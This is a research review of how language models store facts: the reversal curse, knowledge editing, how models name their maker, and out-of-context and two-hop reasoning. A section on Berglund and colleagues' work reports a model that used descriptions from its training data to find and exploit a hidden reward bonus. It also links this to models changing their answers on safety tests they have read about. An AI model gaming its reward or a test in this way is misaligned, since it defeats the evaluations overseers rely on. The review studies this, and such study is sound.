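| the entity | the entity | 99.99% | 99.49 |
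| the entity | the relation | 91.37% | 0.13 |
| the relation | the entity | 30.95% | −3.83 |
| the relation | the relation | 100% | 98.51 |

Each edit worked for its own kind of question, but probably neither had much effect on the other kind. The relation-side edit mostly failed to change which city the model named. The entity-side edit had a high success percentage on relation questions, but its average lead was only 0.13 percentage points. Another editing method scored 83% on relation questions in GPT-2 XL even though its entity-side edits succeeded only 30% of the time on entity questions, so a high percentage on relation questions isn't good evidence that an edit carried over. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same percentages without the average leads, which makes it look as though editing the entity can also alter the relation.

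Wei and colleagues infer that models store knowledge of entities and knowledge of relations partly in different places. They support this with causal tracing, which ROME's inventors had used to choose where to edit. The experimenter adds noise to some of the words in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones recover it. Earlier work had added noise to the subject's name, and the results pointed to the feed-forward layers. Wei and colleagues found that attention layers in the middle of the network mattered too when they added noise to the words for the relation. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) also traced relations but chose a different place to edit, the fifth feed-forward layer.

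The two-vector model suggests a simpler explanation that doesn't require separate stores. The entity-side edit trains the model to produce "Manila", while the relation-side edit trains it to produce "twin city" from text that already contains "Manila". These are different predictions from different inputs, so we have no reason to expect a small change to one to alter the other. The same should apply to a model's knowledge of its developer. Training on "Who made you?" would teach it to produce "Latent AI", which might do little to help it answer "What is your relation to Latent AI?". None of these experiments edited what a model says about itself, so this is only a prediction.

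### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

ROME's inventors took its success as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also located the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that this match did not hold for individual facts. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact explained only a further 0.1%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so it could overwrite a fact in layers where tracing showed little sign of it.

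*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports an even clearer failure, though with truthfulness instead of single facts. An earlier method had picked out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within its attention layers) as the place where the model represents truth. The best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as finetuning the whole model did. But the best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, and so did editing a single head, for five of the 24 heads tested this way.

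These results weaken any claim that a model stores relations in one place and entities in another. They don't affect the finding that an edit made for one question leaves the answer to another unchanged, because that finding is about the model's answers, not the edit's location. But a small edit to the weights may simply override the answer to one kind of question, so the knowledge the model gained in pretraining could be organised quite differently.

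### One concept in two roles

Wang and Sun argue that models fail to reverse facts because of how they represent entities. They first trained standard transformers on data without names, in which each person or thing was a single unit with its own learned vector. The data gave thousands of facts in both orders and others in only one. The models learned to supply the missing order, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0% regardless of the number of layers or whether the model used the same token vectors for input and output.

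Ordinary next-token training taught these models to reverse facts, which conflicts with a broad reading of the 2024 proofs. Wang and Sun's experiment was larger, with thousands of entities and three million training steps, compared with 200 pairs for Zhu, Huang and colleagues. Wang and Sun's models also appear to have used the same vector to represent each entity as an input and to score it as a possible answer.

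Wang and Sun see the failure with names as a case of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain or network joins scattered information into one concept. A model represents "Pangolin" in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write it. They conjecture that nothing makes these representations the same, so what the model learns about Pangolin as an answer is not available when Pangolin is the subject of a question.

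They call their second proposed cause entanglement. Suppose two names produce activity α and β in the layer that recognises names, and training should move their representations, a and b, in the directions that reduce the loss L. A training step actually changes a by

−η (α · α) ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The second term is interference from the other name, and it grows with the overlap between the names. If this is right, successive versions of a chatbot should be a particularly hard case, because their names may differ by one digit. However, Wang and Sun used only invented two-part names.

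To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the next entity's representation, as its own recognition layers would produce it, instead of the next word. This makes an entity's representation more alike in the two roles, and the model could then reverse many facts. It performed worse with more layers and with more overlap between names, as entanglement would predict, and adding a memory layer that keeps names apart helped a great deal. That layer did not help a standard transformer, so the separation between roles seems to be the first obstacle. However, Wang and Sun had to supply the positions of the entities, and they acknowledge that their solution is tailored to this task.

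### Is the trouble with inverses or with word order?

The 2026 study of invented families by Zhu, Liu and colleagues counts against another explanation, that a model may fail because it doesn't understand that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. Success depended on which name the question started from, even for friendship, which is the same relation in both directions.

When Zhu, Liu and colleagues stated people's jobs both ways in the training text, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", the gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared. It also disappeared in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and so doesn't always predict from left to right. The researchers present the diffusion result only as a qualitative comparison, because their training method for that model was still immature.

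The evidence that the models understood inverses is less convincing. Models that had read about 2,000 sets of invented people did well on forward questions that used an inverse relation, but scored close to zero when they had to apply the same rule to new names in a prompt, which took more data to learn. Each person seems to have appeared in only one relationship, so a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by recalling the only name it had read after A, without knowing what "son" means. This doesn't weaken the case that word order matters. If anything, it supports it, since much of the models' success could come from recalling whatever followed a name.

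### Which accounts can be true together

The gradient argument is about which numbers a training step changes, and the word-order result is the behaviour that follows, so the two are easily compatible. Much of this could happen in one-way memories in the feed-forward layers, though the editing experiments can't establish that. The binding account is also compatible with the gradient argument, and it tries to explain why a model with many shared layers doesn't join the two roles of a name. Having separate input and output vectors for Latent AI is a very simple case of the same failure.

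Next-token training can produce reversible facts. Kim and colleagues trained transformers that could reverse facts under special conditions, as did Wang and Sun, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with suitably altered data.

Word order doesn't seem to be the only cause of reversal failures. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that they persist in diffusion models, which don't read only from left to right, and that an edit made for one question may have no effect on its reverse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found signs that models trained to answer in both directions store two separate entries. Removing the obstacle of word order seems to give a model a second way to retrieve the fact without binding its two ends into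 one concept.

Researchers still disagree about whether models store the association in both directions. Some concluded from multiple-choice tests that models do, and merely fail to retrieve it. On the gradient account, text that states a fact in only one order hardly trains the reverse association, so there may be nothing to retrieve unless other text states the fact in the opposite order.

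## Does a model name its maker correctly however it is asked?

Experiments on invented names control the order in which the two parts of a fact appear in training. A deployed model gets information about its maker from several kinds of text, and each kind helps with some questions more than others. These can include pretraining documents about the company, training examples written by the developer, training text produced by other models, and a system prompt that contains the answer.

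### Where the maker's name comes from

Pretraining text can describe only models that already existed when people wrote it. Tülu 3, a chat model from the research institute Ai2, came out in November 2024. Ai2 built it on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) notes that Llama 3.1 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Llama 3.1's training data could have included text about ChatGPT, Claude and perhaps Ai2's earlier Tülu models, but not about Tülu 3. Famous models appear in pretraining text both before and after their makers' names, but a model that nobody has heard of yet doesn't appear there at all, so there is no link to its maker to recall.

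The developer has to supply the missing fact in finetuning. *Tulu 3 Datasets* includes the examples that Ai2 wrote for this purpose. In the first, the user asks the assistant about itself, and it replies that it is a chatbot created by Ai2. In the second, the user asks for its name, and it replies "Tülu". Both times the user asks about "you" and the assistant answers with a name. The user doesn't ask what Ai2 has made in either example.

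A third source is text that other models wrote. Developers often train a new model on the answers of an older, larger one. This is called distillation, and it costs much less than starting from scratch. Krishna and Jain (2026) argue in *STEMMA* that the new model can pick up the older one's way of describing itself along with its abilities. This could also happen by accident, because people paste their conversations with chatbots into web pages. Ai2 took 100,000 of Tülu 3's finetuning prompts from a collection of real conversations with GPT-4, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), its account of the training. It also filtered all its datasets for certain keywords, including "OpenAI".

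Finally, the system prompt can state the answer. In July 2025, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji got the web versions of three chatbots to repeat the start of their system prompts (*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, 2025). All three prompts named the assistant and its maker within the first few lines. ChatGPT's began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Developers don't usually publish these prompts, so the wording relies on what the chatbots repeated. At least one version of Tülu 3's prompt is public. Ollama's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, a package for running the model on one's own computer, has a default system prompt that names the model and identifies the Allen Institute for AI as its developer. Someone who runs the same model without that package may not include such a line.

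| Source | Typical wording | Questions it should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | "OpenAI released GPT-4" and "GPT-4 is a model from OpenAI" | Both directions, for models that were already well known |
| The developer's examples | "Who made you?", then the company's name | From "you" to the maker |
| Other models' answers | "I'm ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" | From "you" to the wrong maker |
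| System prompt | "You are Pangolin, made by Latent AI" | Both directions, for the one model it names |

The last column is mostly a prediction from experiments on invented names. Researchers have been able to check only the entry for the developer's examples against published training data.

### How 24 examples taught Tülu 3 who made it

Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's finetuning data, which commercial developers seldom do. It wrote 24 identity examples and repeated each ten times, making 240 of the 939,344 prompts in the first stage of finetuning, or about one in 3,900. It did not use them in the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Murray and colleagues count 220 identity prompts. The keyword filter may explain the difference if it removed two of the original examples for mentioning a company such as OpenAI, leaving ten copies of 22.

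This small set trained Tülu 3 to name Ai2 as its maker, but it also led the model to sometimes name Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models. Murray and colleagues discuss the example of Claude, which Anthropic announced in March 2023, nine months before Llama 3.1's cutoff. The base model's training data therefore very probably included who made Claude, and finetuning on a different question interfered with the model's recall of that fact.

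To find the cause, they used a tool that traces a strange answer back to the training data. A language model lists the features of the answer and picks out the one that makes it wrong, here that it credits an AI system to Ai2. The tool then finds the 1,000 most similar features in the training answers and looks at the questions that prompted those answers. For 212 of the 1,000, the question asked who had created an AI model. Only about 220 examples in the whole dataset concerned the model's identity, so 212 is close to the maximum possible.

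Murray and colleagues don't report how often Tülu 3 makes this mistake. Their tracing also shows only that the answer resembles certain training examples, so they looked for stronger evidence of cause in a similar mistake. Tülu 3's data included about 250 examples that reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of the rejection examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Either change made the false denials rarer, while the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Tülu 3 probably overgeneralized from its identity examples in the same way, and adding questions about other companies' models to its training data would probably have made the mistake rarer.

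### An answer that belongs to a kind of question

A training example that pairs "Who made you?" with "Ai2" fits two rules. One is that Ai2 made the system that is answering. The other is that "Ai2" is the answer to questions about who made an AI model. Both rules predict such examples perfectly, so the training data can distinguish them only if it also includes a question about another developer's model.

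A small calculation shows how strongly the second rule can win. Suppose a model represents each question by a few numbers. The first is 3 if the question asks who made an AI model, and the others are 1 or 0 depending on which model it is about:

- "Who made you?" is k = (3, 1, 0).
- "Who made Claude?" is k′ = (3, 0, 1).

The score for answering "Ai2" is w · k, where w is a set of weights that training adjusts. The training target is a score of 1 for "Who made you?", and the smallest weights that achieve it are (0.3, 0.1, 0). With these weights, "Who made Claude?" scores 0.9, although no training example mentioned Claude. This 0.9 is the overlap (k · k′)/(k · k), which also determined how far a ROME edit spreads to other questions.

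More copies of "Who made you?" would not help, because the weights already fit that question exactly. Contrasting examples do help. If training also includes n questions about n other companies' models, each with a target score of 0 for "Ai2", the score for a model that appeared in none of them becomes

9 / (10 + 9n)

which is 0.90 with no contrasting examples, 0.47 with one and 0.09 with ten. The numbers are invented, and a real network has far more features to work with, but the calculation agrees with the result on inventions. It also suggests why so few examples could have such a broad effect. They had no competition from other examples of the same kind of question.

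The answer to "Which models did Ai2 make?" is a model, not a maker. In this scheme the question would not share the large first feature, so training on "Who made you?" would have little or no effect on how a model answers it. That training could therefore make a model name Ai2 far too often when asked for a maker, yet the model could still fail to name Tülu 3 when asked which models Ai2 made.

Replacing "you" with "Claude" in the question "Who made you?" sometimes doesn't change Tülu 3's answer. It would have if the model had stored a fact about one entity, so part of what it learned is tied to the form of the question. A tester who asks only "Who made you?" would mark Tülu 3 correct and miss this problem.

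An older commercial model may have a similar weakness. People had accused the Chinese company iFlytek of repackaging ChatGPT after replies from its Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as the developer. iFlytek denied this and blamed links to OpenAI in widely used training data. When Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested Spark for *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), it answered every question about its identity with the same two-sentence introduction, which gave its name and its maker. They count this as a rapid improvement. The stock reply stopped the false claims, but it is weak evidence that the model can use the fact anywhere else.

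### Seven of 27 models in 2024

Li and colleagues made an early attempt to measure identity confusion across many models. They collected questions from the internet and used a language model to write variations, for a total of 77. They also questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese, and vice versa. Seven of the 27 models made false claims about their identity.

They divided these claims into six types:

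1. Self-identification confusion, in which the model gives another model's name.
2. Reference confusion, in which it sends the user to another company's website or documentation.
3. Capabilities confusion, in which it claims abilities that it lacks.
4. Profile confusion, in which it describes its purpose, version or background wrongly.
5. Relationship confusion, in which it claims a link with a company that had nothing to do with it.
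6. Creation confusion, in which it names the wrong creator.

Creation confusion made up 63% of the cases Li and colleagues observed. Models almost never gave a wrong name when asked who they were, although press reports had mostly been about that mistake. The researchers suggest that developers had corrected it because it attracted so much attention. If so, correcting models' answers about their name did not automatically correct their answers about their maker, as one would expect if each kind of question needs its own training.

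The figures are rough, though. The categories overlap, since a response naming OpenAI as the model's developer could count under relationship or creation. The study gives the number of affected proprietary models as two in its text and three in one of its tables. All of the models are at least two years old, so the 26% is weak evidence about current ones.

Li and colleagues collected earlier incidents, including one involving Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When a user asked it in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and denied that Google had. It still named Baidu when the user repeated the question in English, but its earlier answers were in the conversation by then, so it may only have been continuing them. Gemini-Pro also claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. The language of a question probably affects which training text the question most resembles,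 and Chinese text about chatbots mentions Baidu more often than English text does.

### Indirect questions in 2026

Krishna and Jain expected most models to answer direct questions about themselves adequately, so they asked indirectly. They hid three questions in stories, hypothetical situations and pictures: which model is this, which company developed it, and which country is that company from? They started ten separate conversations with each of their 12 prompts, but gave models that couldn't read images only the nine text prompts. If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last.

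A third model judged the conversations. The strict score is the share in which the model made a direct false claim about itself, and the lenient score also counts hedged claims and claims made while playing a role. Scores varied widely across the 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 had a strict score of 82% and a lenient score of 96%, Qwen3.5-Plus had 74% and 92%, and Step-3.5-Flash had 66% and 81%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B scored close to zero. Most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

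Newer versions did much better. The strict score for Moonshot's Kimi fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and the score for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers added identity training, but they could not confirm it. Because scores can change this much between neighbouring versions, one model's score is weak evidence about its successor.

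MiniMax-M2.5's 82% score comes from prompts that Krishna and Jain designed to produce false claims, so it does not show that the model usually misnames its maker in ordinary use. A model writing a story may also include a false claim as part of the fiction. The strict score should leave those cases out, but when Krishna and Jain checked some of the verdicts by hand, they found that the judge was inconsistent in separating direct claims from indirect ones. A low score is also ambiguous because only false claims count. A model that evaded every question would score zero, the same as one that always named its maker correctly. The study does show that several models released in the past year or so stopped giving the right answer when the question changed form.

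A separate survey in *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that 11 of 41 commercial models said another company had developed them. Three of those 11 dropped the claim when challenged.

### GPT-4o with and without a system prompt

Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o in two settings. On ChatGPT's website, it has a system prompt that names ChatGPT and OpenAI. Through OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access the model, it had no system prompt. They asked which AI model it was and, in separate questions, which version of GPT, of Gemini and of Claude it was, so two of the four questions were based on the wrong model family. They asked each question ten times on the website and 20 times through the API, where they also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash.

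| The question assumes | GPT-4o, website | GPT-4o, API | Gemini 2.0 Flash, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4, or ChatGPT based on GPT-4 | Usually GPT-4, sometimes GPT-3.5 | Usually trained by Google, no model name |
| It is GPT | GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo | Usually GPT-4, sometimes GPT-3.5 | Usually trained by Google |
| It is Gemini | Corrects the user | Usually corrects the user | Usually trained by Google, no model name |
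| It is Claude | Corrects the user | Nearly always "based on Claude 2.0" | Usually Claude, trained by Anthropic |

Without a system prompt, one word in the question was enough to change the maker that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash named. Politeness towards a mistaken user can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o usually denied being Gemini, and Gemini usually denied being GPT. Both accepted a false identity mainly when it was Claude, and Lehr and colleagues do not know why.

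Even on the website, GPT-4o called itself GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo, the names of its predecessors. The start of its system prompt named ChatGPT and OpenAI but not GPT-4o. The model probably used the names of versions it had read about in training, because pretraining text is out of date by the time a model is released.

The website and the API differ in more than the system prompt, for instance in the tools available to the model. So Lehr and colleagues ran a cleaner test through the API, changing only one line of the system prompt. They gave the model words such as "I" and "they" and had it place one of two model names after each. GPT-4o matched "GPT" with the words for itself, and the rival's name with the words for others, about 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, 6% when told it was Gemini, and 0.1% when told it was Claude. The line had a weaker effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose figure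 fell from 81% to 44% with GPT as the rival.

A false line in the system prompt worked about as well on GPT-4o as a true one, so a correct answer from a model with a system prompt doesn't show that the model learned anything about itself in training.

Without a system prompt, four newer models that reason before answering did far better. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, even when the question assumed the wrong one. The model refused to answer in two of the other six. The comparison can't show whether the reasoning helped or these models had better identity training.

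### Three reasons for a wrong answer

One-way storage, contaminated data and a missing system prompt could each lead a model to name the wrong maker, but each would produce a different pattern of mistakes.

One-way storage could make "Who made you?" hard for a model whose training text always put the company first, but not for a model trained on that exact question, as Tülu 3 was. It also doesn't explain why a model would name one particular rival, since it would only leave the right answer no more likely than others.

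Contaminated training data can lead a model to name the wrong developer. If the data contains many conversations in which an assistant says that OpenAI made it, then "OpenAI" is a good prediction when a user asks who made the model. This fits the false claims that Krishna and Jain recorded, and the models that named Baidu in Chinese. If about 220 examples can teach Tülu 3 to name Ai2, a few hundred stray conversations might be enough to teach another model the wrong name, particularly if its developer added few examples with the right one.

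A model's false claim about its maker does not prove that its developer copied a rival's model. Li and colleagues compared how often models used each part of speech, and found that models that confused their identity with another's had clearly different outputs from it. They concluded that the models had hallucinated the answer, or made it up, and that copying was not the cause. Their evidence counts against a company secretly passing its users' questions to ChatGPT, but it is much weaker against distillation, because a model could learn a rival's name from some borrowed conversations and still write in a different style. Krishna and Jain, who lean towards distillation, describe their own results as correlational. Training on ordinary web text would also explain the false claims, without deliberate borrowing.

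GPT-4o misidentified itself as Claude only when the system prompt line naming ChatGPT was absent. The missing line explains when the mistake appeared, but not why the model named Claude in particular. The four reasoning models did well without a system prompt, so a model can also learn its family well enough in training. The system prompt seems to act more as a correction to whatever the model learned. Murray and colleagues likewise report that a system prompt can suppress some unwanted habits that models pick up in finetuning.

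The Tülu 3 mistake fits none of the three. Tülu 3 said that its own maker, Ai2, had built a rival's model, whereas contaminated data would lead it to say that a rival had built Tülu 3. Ai2's examples were accurate, and the model had learned from them in the direction they were written, but nothing limited the answer "Ai2" to questions about Tülu 3.

### Which models did this company make?

None of these studies tested the reverse query, from a developer to its models. Krishna and Jain ask for the model's name, its maker and the maker's country. Lehr and colleagues ask what model is answering. Murray and colleagues trace the mistake using questions about a model's creator. The closest is Li and colleagues' relationship confusion category, where a question might be "What is your relationship with OpenAI?" That question starts from a company, but it mentions both parties, so the model doesn't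 have to recall either.

A direct comparison would require asking a language model both "Who made model X?" and "Which models did developer Y make?" about the same pairs of models and developers. These studies don't measure the size of any gap between the two, so the best evidence for one still comes from tests on celebrities, invented people and Wikipedia facts.

The gap may well be small for famous older models but large for a model's own name. Suppose someone asks Tülu 3, without a system prompt, which models Ai2 has made. Its pretraining text might mention earlier Tülu models, but Tülu 3 did not exist when that text was collected, and Ai2's examples appear to train the model only to name Ai2 when asked about "you". The model might therefore give a reasonable list of Ai2's models that leaves out Tülu 3. A system prompt would add the missing name, but not the names of Ai2's other new models.

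Comparing the two scores would take care, because a gap could appear even if models stored every fact in both directions. A model has one maker, but a company may have dozens of models, and the list grows every few months. Guessing is also easier in one direction. Suppose there are five companies with 20 models each. A model that doesn't know who made what would guess the right company for a given model one time in five, but given a company, it would guess the particular model wanted only one time in 100. Accepting any model from that company would make the question too easy, since one famous example would be enough to pass.

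## Can a model apply a description of itself?

The question "Who made you?" tests whether a model can produce a name. But much of what people write about an AI system describes what the system does, such as which language it uses or how its developer scores its answers. A model given such a description might repeat it without behaving as described. The behaviour matters more for safety, because information about how a safety test works is a problem mainly if it changes the model's answers on the test.

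### Seven chatbots and no demonstrations

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues tried to teach base models the habits of seven invented chatbots through descriptions alone.

| Chatbot | Task |
|---|---|
| Pangolin | Answer in German |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective |
| Aardvark | Give a country's international calling code |
| Kakapo | Extract the name from the input |
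| Narwhal | Give the sentiment of the input |
| Quokka | Always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" |

The finetuning documents described each task but contained no example of a chatbot doing it. At test time, the prompt named a chatbot and gave a question, and the model had to recall that chatbot's task. The experimenters asked 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the scores.

First they finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. Training on the data five times gave a lower score than training on it once.

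They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways. One rewrite of the sentence about Pangolin was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". With these paraphrases, the model scored 17%. This is a clear improvement but still low, since a model that did one of the seven tasks perfectly and failed the other six would score 14%.

The experimenters also tried adding demonstrations by three other chatbots, hoping the model would learn to expect chatbots to behave as described. Paraphrases alone raised the score above the baseline, but demonstrations alone did not. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and Llama-1 families.

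### Why 300 sentences teach more than 300 copies

Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrasing helps, but a small calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a model represents each wording of "Pangolin answers in German" by a vector k. One part of k, with squared length a, is the same for every wording. The rest, with squared length b, is peculiar to that wording and at right angles to everything else. Training adjusts a set of weights w until the score for "German", w · k, is 1 for every wording in the data. If there are n different wordings, the smallest weights that achieve this give a new wording a score of

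na / (na + b)

Suppose the peculiar part is much larger, with b = 9a. The score for a new wording is then 0.10 after training on one wording, 0.53 after ten and 0.97 after 300. Training on 300 copies of one sentence still gives a score of 0.10, because the copies count as one wording. The model has fitted that sentence perfectly, but mostly by using features that no other sentence has.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation covers only the link between Pangolin and the word "German". A question about the weather has little in common with any description of Pangolin, and the right response is a sentence in German, not the word "German". Paraphrases should therefore improve a model's ability to recite a description much more than its ability to follow one.

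### Reciting and acting

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could recite the descriptions by using 50 prompts that the models had not seen in training and checking the replies for keywords. With enough data, even the smallest models recited the descriptions about as well as the test allowed, but they improved much less at acting on them.

Some of this gap comes from how well models can do the tasks, not from how they store facts. Smaller models were also worse when the description was in the prompt. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code will fail to act as Aardvark however well it has learned what Aardvark does. A fair measure of the gap between stating and acting would compare a model that has learned the description with the same model reading it in the prompt. The tasks were also familiar. GPT-3 already knew German, so the descriptions only had to call up an existing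 skill. A description of a new behaviour would probably be harder to follow.

Real training data also contains conflicting claims about AI systems, so the experimenters tested whether a model could learn which source to believe. They attributed each description to one of two invented news outlets, which disagreed about every chatbot. For 40 of the 60 chatbots, the data also showed the chatbot's true behaviour, which matched one outlet more often than the other. When asked about the remaining 20, GPT-3 gave the more reliable outlet's version 92% of the time if that outlet was right about three chatbots in four, and at least 98% of the time if it was right about nine in ten or more. However, the model only had to name the task, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

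A description might affect a model that is still in training more than a low score for acting on it suggests. In their last experiment, the researchers trained Llama-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The prompt asked in English for a film review and didn't mention German. A review could earn up to 1 point for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of 10 points for being in German. A model finetuned on documents about Pangolin found the bonus quickly and was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A control model, finetuned on the same documents without the ones about Pangolin, never found it.

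The Pangolin documents only had to make the model reply in German occasionally, because the reward then reinforced those replies. Afterwards the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit no longer depended on the description.

### Latent AI's assistant

In these tests, the prompt contained the chatbot's name, which also appeared in every document about its task. Berglund and colleagues made the problem harder by replacing the name with an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant". Some documents linked the alias to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked the alias to German. The model therefore had to combine the two facts without seeing the name Pangolin in the prompt.

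The best model, Llama-13B, averaged 9%. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. So the models could sometimes combine the facts, but success depended heavily on the task and the prompt.

The order of the names may also matter. If every document had read "Pangolin comes from Latent" instead of "Latent released Pangolin", the reversal curse would probably have blocked the first step, from Latent to Pangolin, and the model would not have answered in German.

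### Russ's spouse was born in Showing

The alias test requires a model to join two facts and then act on the result, so a model could fail at either step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested only the first step. They invented 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked the model to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

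They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on thirty paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the sets, the training data also contained the two-hop question with its answer, so the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243 sets, the training data contained only the separate facts, and the two-hop question appeared only in the test.

The models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they first wrote out that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama 3 and another model, Qwen 2.5, the researchers also measured the probability of the right city, in case it was higher than chance even when the models didn't choose that city. It was about the same as the probability of a city taken at random from the other answers.

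The failure was specific to facts that the model had learned separately and recently.

| Where the model got the two facts | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both from finetuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Both from finetuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both from the prompt | Above chance |
| One from finetuning, the other from pretraining | About 20% correct |

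The result for facts in the same document is weaker evidence than it seems that the model combines them. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing trains the model to predict Showing after Russ. The model could learn that link directly, without using Hay.

The last row of the table is the most convincing because no document could have linked the person to the answer. The researchers taught Llama 3 that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released, without naming it. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only 20% of the combined questions correctly. That is roughly a third of what it could have scored if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

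A new chatbot's knowledge about itself would include both kinds of pair of facts. For example, to name the city where its maker is based without a system prompt, Tülu 3 has to combine who made it, which it learned in finetuning, with the institute's location, which it may have learned in pretraining. This resembles the question about Scala. A question that goes from Ai2 to Tülu 3 and then to a detail about Tülu 3 requires two new facts, so it should be much harder to answer without written reasoning. None of these studies tested either kind of question.

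### The middle item has two jobs

The model may have stored the two facts in the wrong layers. Information passes through a network's layers in one direction, so a model that looks up Russ's spouse in a late layer can't go back to an earlier layer to find where she was born. Balesni and colleagues note that if this were the only obstacle, about half the pairs should be in a usable order by chance. They trained the earlier layers on marriages and the later ones on birthplaces to put every pair in order, but the models still failed. They also rewarded models for representing Hay internally while reading "Russ's spouse". Those models failed too, because they learned to represent the spouse for the training questions but not for new ones.

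Their own explanation is that Hay has to play two roles. In "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce Hay as an output. In "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to use Hay as an input. In the model with two vectors per name, training on the marriage moves u(Russ) and v(Hay) towards each other, and training on the birthplace does the same for u(Hay) and v(Showing). Neither step connects v(Hay) with u(Hay), so there is no path from Russ to Showing. Writing the word "Hay" supplies the missing connection, because the model then reads its own output as input.

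This is the same separation of roles that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse, so one weakness may explain both failures. But that weakness doesn't explain why models can join two facts when only one comes from pretraining, which Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain either.

In a later experiment, described in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts and kept some of those facts out of every two-hop example. The model could learn to answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had appeared as the second step in training, whether or not its first fact had been in a two-hop example. If the second fact was one of those kept out, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model knew that fact well when asked for it alone.

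The first step worked in both cases. By the fifth layer, the model had usually identified the middle item, and the researchers could replace its internal representation of that item with one taken from a different fact about the same item without making the answer wrong. The problem was in the later layers. When the model answers a simple question, it has found the answer by the fifth layer, and the remaining layers only have to turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, those layers must look up another fact, which they never had to learn to do for the facts set aside.

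On this account, Scala may work as a middle item because pretraining text gave the model practice in looking up facts about it at a late stage, whereas Hay appeared in only a few sentences. A chatbot released last month would be more like Hay. This guess extrapolates from very small models to large ones, but it fits both sets of results.

### Learning to join facts, then losing it

Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by running the same four layers twice, so that the second lookup used the same layers as the first. This network, called a looped transformer, answered every kind of two-hop question in their tests.

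Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, show that the fix is more fragile than this suggests. Earlier experiments trained models to predict only the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen trained models on 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop sentences, and left half the facts out of the two-hop sentences. On questions about the omitted facts, an ordinary transformer, a plain looped one and a third published design all scored 1.2% or less. They think a plain looped model would need many more two-hop examples per fact than they gave it.

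They then built looped models that pass the middle item to the second loop in the form it has when the model reads it as a word. This is close to writing "Hay" and reading it back, except that it happens inside the network. Two of the three versions answered the questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. With ordinary training on every token, one of those two never learned to answer them.

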